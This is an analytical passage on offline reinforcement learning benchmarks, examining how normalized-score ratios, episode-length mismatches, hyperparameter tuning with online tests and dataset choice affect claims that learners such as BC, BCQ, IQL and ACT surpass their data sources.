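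On Atari, filtered BC has the highest interquartile mean, 0.986, followed by BC at 0.953, CQL at 0.911 and DT at 0.840. Filtered BC scored above 1 on 28 of the 52 games, BC on 25 and CQL on 24. The source agent sampled its actions from its policy, so a clone that always takes the most likely action can score higher by removing that noise. In Pong, BC and filtered BC both scored about 1.87. A perfect game scores 21 points and random play about −21, so the recorded games must have averaged less than 2 points.

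Filtering raised scores substantially in some games, from 1.087 to 2.580 on Asterix and from 0.515 to 1.051 on Tutankham. It uses rewards only to choose which episodes to copy.

### When a high ratio is not an improvement

The source policies for the hopper and the pendulum had low mean scores because they fell early, so the learners' gains on those tasks are real. Other high ratios probably come from a mismatch between the recordings and the tests.

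In Kitchen's partial data, BC appears to be 2.6 times as good as the human demonstrators. Farama Foundation's *Partial* lists 156,560 steps in 621 episodes, an average of 252 steps per episode. The environment it specifies runs for 450 steps, does not stop when the robot has finished all four tasks, and keeps finished tasks on the task list. Farama Foundation's *Franka Kitchen* defines the reward at each step as the number of tasks completed in that step, so with these settings a finished task probably keeps earning a point at every later step.

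For example, suppose a demonstrator finishes four tasks, at steps 60, 120, 180 and 240. If the recording stops at step 252, the demonstration earns 192 + 132 + 72 + 12 = 408 points. A robot that copies it exactly and then stands still until step 450 earns 390 + 330 + 270 + 210 = 1,200. If a random policy earns nothing, the copy scores 2.94, about the same as ACT, although it did nothing better than the demonstrator.

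The same problem probably affects the pen-turning task for the robotic hand. BCQ scored 2.592 on the expert data and filtered BC 2.544. Farama Foundation's *Expert* lists recordings that average about 101 steps, while the environment allows 200. Doubling the length can more than double the score, because the random policy also runs for the full 200 steps. If the expert earns 30 points per step and a random policy earns 5, a perfect copy of the expert scores

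(200 × 30 − 200 × 5) / (100 × 30 − 200 × 5) = 2.5

On the same pen data, Younis and colleagues report scores of 110.4 for BC and 117.1 for IQL, using a scale with fixed references. Both scores are far below two and a half times the expert's level.

The ratio is also unstable when the source is barely better than random, which may explain an odd result on Atari. BCQ was by far the worst method overall, but it also had the highest score on any game, 5.669 on Private Eye, with a margin of error of 3.896. BC and filtered BC both scored 1.000 on that game.

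These distortions don't change how the algorithms rank on a single dataset, because their scores share the same denominator, but they do affect claims that a learner has beaten its source. Checking such a claim requires raw returns from recorded and test episodes that have the same time limit and ending rules.

### Tuning and the online tests behind it

The choice of configuration often determines whether an algorithm appears to match the policy that produced its data. In 92% of algorithm-dataset combinations, scores varied more between configurations than between repeated runs of the same configuration. The figure was 83% after excluding outlier configurations. Among the best quarter of configurations, the two kinds of variation were about equal. On the continuous-control tasks, most of the improvement came within the first 25 to 50 configurations, but the ranking of the algorithms kept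 changing after that.

Omi and colleagues found these configurations by running the policies in the environment, which a real offline user cannot do. They also tested a more realistic alternative across six algorithms and 25 environments. For each setting, they took the median value among the best 10% of runs in other environments, then used the resulting configuration on the new task without tuning.

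| Choice of settings | Interquartile mean |
|---|---|
| Defaults in the d3rlpy library | 0.47 |
| Settings carried over from other environments | 0.70 |
| Full tuning on the target environment | 0.93 |

The online tests add roughly the difference between 0.70 and 0.93. Even with them, the six algorithms together scored slightly below their sources.

Selection can also create small apparent gains. If scores follow a normal distribution, the best quarter averages 1.27 standard deviations above the mean. Suppose 200 configurations all match the source exactly and their measured scores differ only by chance, with a standard deviation of 0.02. The best quarter would average 1.025, about the same as the typical result on the MuJoCo robots.

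To check for such luck, Omi and colleagues took a configuration from near the top for each combination and trained it five more times. The overall averages were almost identical, so luck does not explain the broad results. But the check pools all the continuous-control tasks, so it can't confirm a gain as small as 0.02.

Reporting the best checkpoint (a saved version of the policy) from each training run also gives a method an advantage. Younis and colleagues do this, and call it optimistic, while *JumpStart* uses the last checkpoint. For expert data, both studies set the source's level at the dataset's mean, which is 100 on the first study's scale and 1 on the second's. On the hopper's expert data, filtered BC beat its source in the first study, scoring 109.1, but fell well short of it in the second, scoring 0.816. The studies also used different filters and settings, so the choice of checkpoint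 may explain only part of the difference.

*Showing Your Offline Reinforcement Learning Work* (2021) proposes reporting results as a function of the *online evaluation budget*, the number of policies that a user can afford to test in the environment. Its analysis of published results shows that the preferred algorithm can change with this budget. For example, suppose that every configuration of method A scores 0.9, while a fifth of method B's configurations score 1.2 and the rest 0.5. If the user tests K randomly chosen configurations of method B and keeps the best, the expected score is

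1.2 × (1 − 0.8^K) + 0.5 × 0.8^K

| Policies tested online | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.64 |
| 5 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| 20 | 0.90 | 1.19 |

Method B outperforms the source policy only for users who can test many policies, so method A or the source policy is a better choice for someone who can deploy just one.

The alternative is to select policies using the recorded data. Paine, Paduraru and colleagues (2020) found in *Hyperparameter Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* that offline algorithms are sensitive to their settings, but that with careful choices the trained policies can be ranked reliably without running them. One ranking method, fitted Q evaluation, trains a new value network on the data to estimate a finished policy's return. *JumpStart* does not select policies this way, so its scores above 1 show that a good configuration exists, but not that an offline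 user would have found it.

The study includes a model trained to recommend three algorithms for a new dataset, based on features such as episode length and the type of source. Its recommendations included the best algorithm on 63.2% of the datasets, compared with 47.4% for the three algorithms that were best overall. The user still has to choose among the three and tune them.

### Which datasets and which kind of source

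The choice of datasets can also change which algorithm wins. Omi and colleagues drew 2,000 random subsets of each size from the 57 continuous-control datasets and counted how often an algorithm other than the overall winner, ACT, came first on both summary figures.

| Datasets in the subset | Subsets with a different winner |
|---|---|
| 10 | 24.7% |
| 12 | 23.8% |
| 15 | 20.8% |
| 20 | 15.45% |

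Searching these subsets, they also found one of 10 datasets on which DT clearly ranks first and one of 12 on which BCQ does. Many published comparisons use no more datasets than this. The mix of datasets can also determine whether a method seems to improve on its data, since BC averages 1.735 on Kitchen and 0.222 on AntMaze.

The researchers then grouped the datasets by who or what produced them and compared the rankings of the ten algorithms between groups. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, the share of algorithm pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order.

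| Type of source | Datasets | Leading algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Policies trained by reinforcement learning | 32 | IQL |
| Scripted controllers | 8 | BCQ |
| People | 7 | ACT |
| Planner combined with a learned policy | 6 | ACT |
| Clones, wholly or partly | 4 | DT |

Agreement between groups averaged only about 0.17. Mandlekar and colleagues had already found that results from machine-generated data did not carry over to human demonstrations. In the new comparison, there were similar disagreements between different kinds of machine-generated data.

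However, random groups of the same sizes agreed only slightly better, at about 0.26. With ten algorithms, the difference amounts to about two of 45 pairs. Most of the disagreement would therefore have appeared even if the type of source had no effect.

The type of source is also tied to the task. The eight scripted datasets are the eight PointMaze datasets, and the six that combine a planner with a learned policy are the six AntMaze datasets. BCQ's lead on scripted data could equally be due to the PointMaze task, which is to guide a ball through a maze.

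The robotic hand allows a fairer comparison, because people, trained agents and clones all supplied data for the same four tasks. Filtered BC exceeded its source on all four datasets from trained agents and on none of the four from people. But each human dataset contains only 25 demonstrations, so the failures may be due to too little data rather than anything particular to human behaviour.

### Three skill levels instead of a controlled scale

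*JumpStart* measures learners against many different sources, but it does not make any one source worse by controlled amounts. Minari's simple, medium and expert tiers come closest to this. For the hopper, the three tiers are from the same training run after 1, 4 and 25 million steps. Each cell shows filtered BC's score, then BCQ's.

| Robot | Simple | Medium | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1.094 / 1.153 | 1.029 / 1.035 | 1.003 / 0.997 |
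| Half cheetah | 1.040 / 1.049 | 1.144 / 0.954 | 0.862 / 0.910 |
| Hopper | 1.940 / 1.819 | 1.255 / 1.226 | 0.816 / 0.644 |
| Walker | 1.033 / 1.035 | 1.075 / 1.018 | 0.973 / 0.986 |

BCQ's score falls on all four robots as the source improves. This is weak evidence that value learning is most useful with poor data, because filtered BC does about as well or better on the simple data for every robot except the ant, where BCQ leads by 0.06.

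The scores fall partly because better sources leave less room for improvement. According to Farama Foundation's *Expert*, the hopper's expert data contain 999,164 steps in 1,086 episodes, or about 920 per episode. Avoiding every fall would add only about 9% to that source's return, compared with about 95% for the simple source. As in D4RL, coverage can change with the tier, and three tiers are too few to show where a learner stops improving on its source. A controlled test would apply the same tuning effort to a series of sources, each slightly worse than the last, and report raw returns alongside the ratios.
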